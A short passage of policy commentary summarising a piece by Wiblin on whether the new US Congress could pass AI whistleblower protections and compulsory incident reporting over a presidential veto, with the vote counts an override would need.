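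In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports could win enough votes to override a presidential veto. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. These measures could become law before any licensing requirement does. But until Congress also restricts what companies do internally, employees will have few violations to report.
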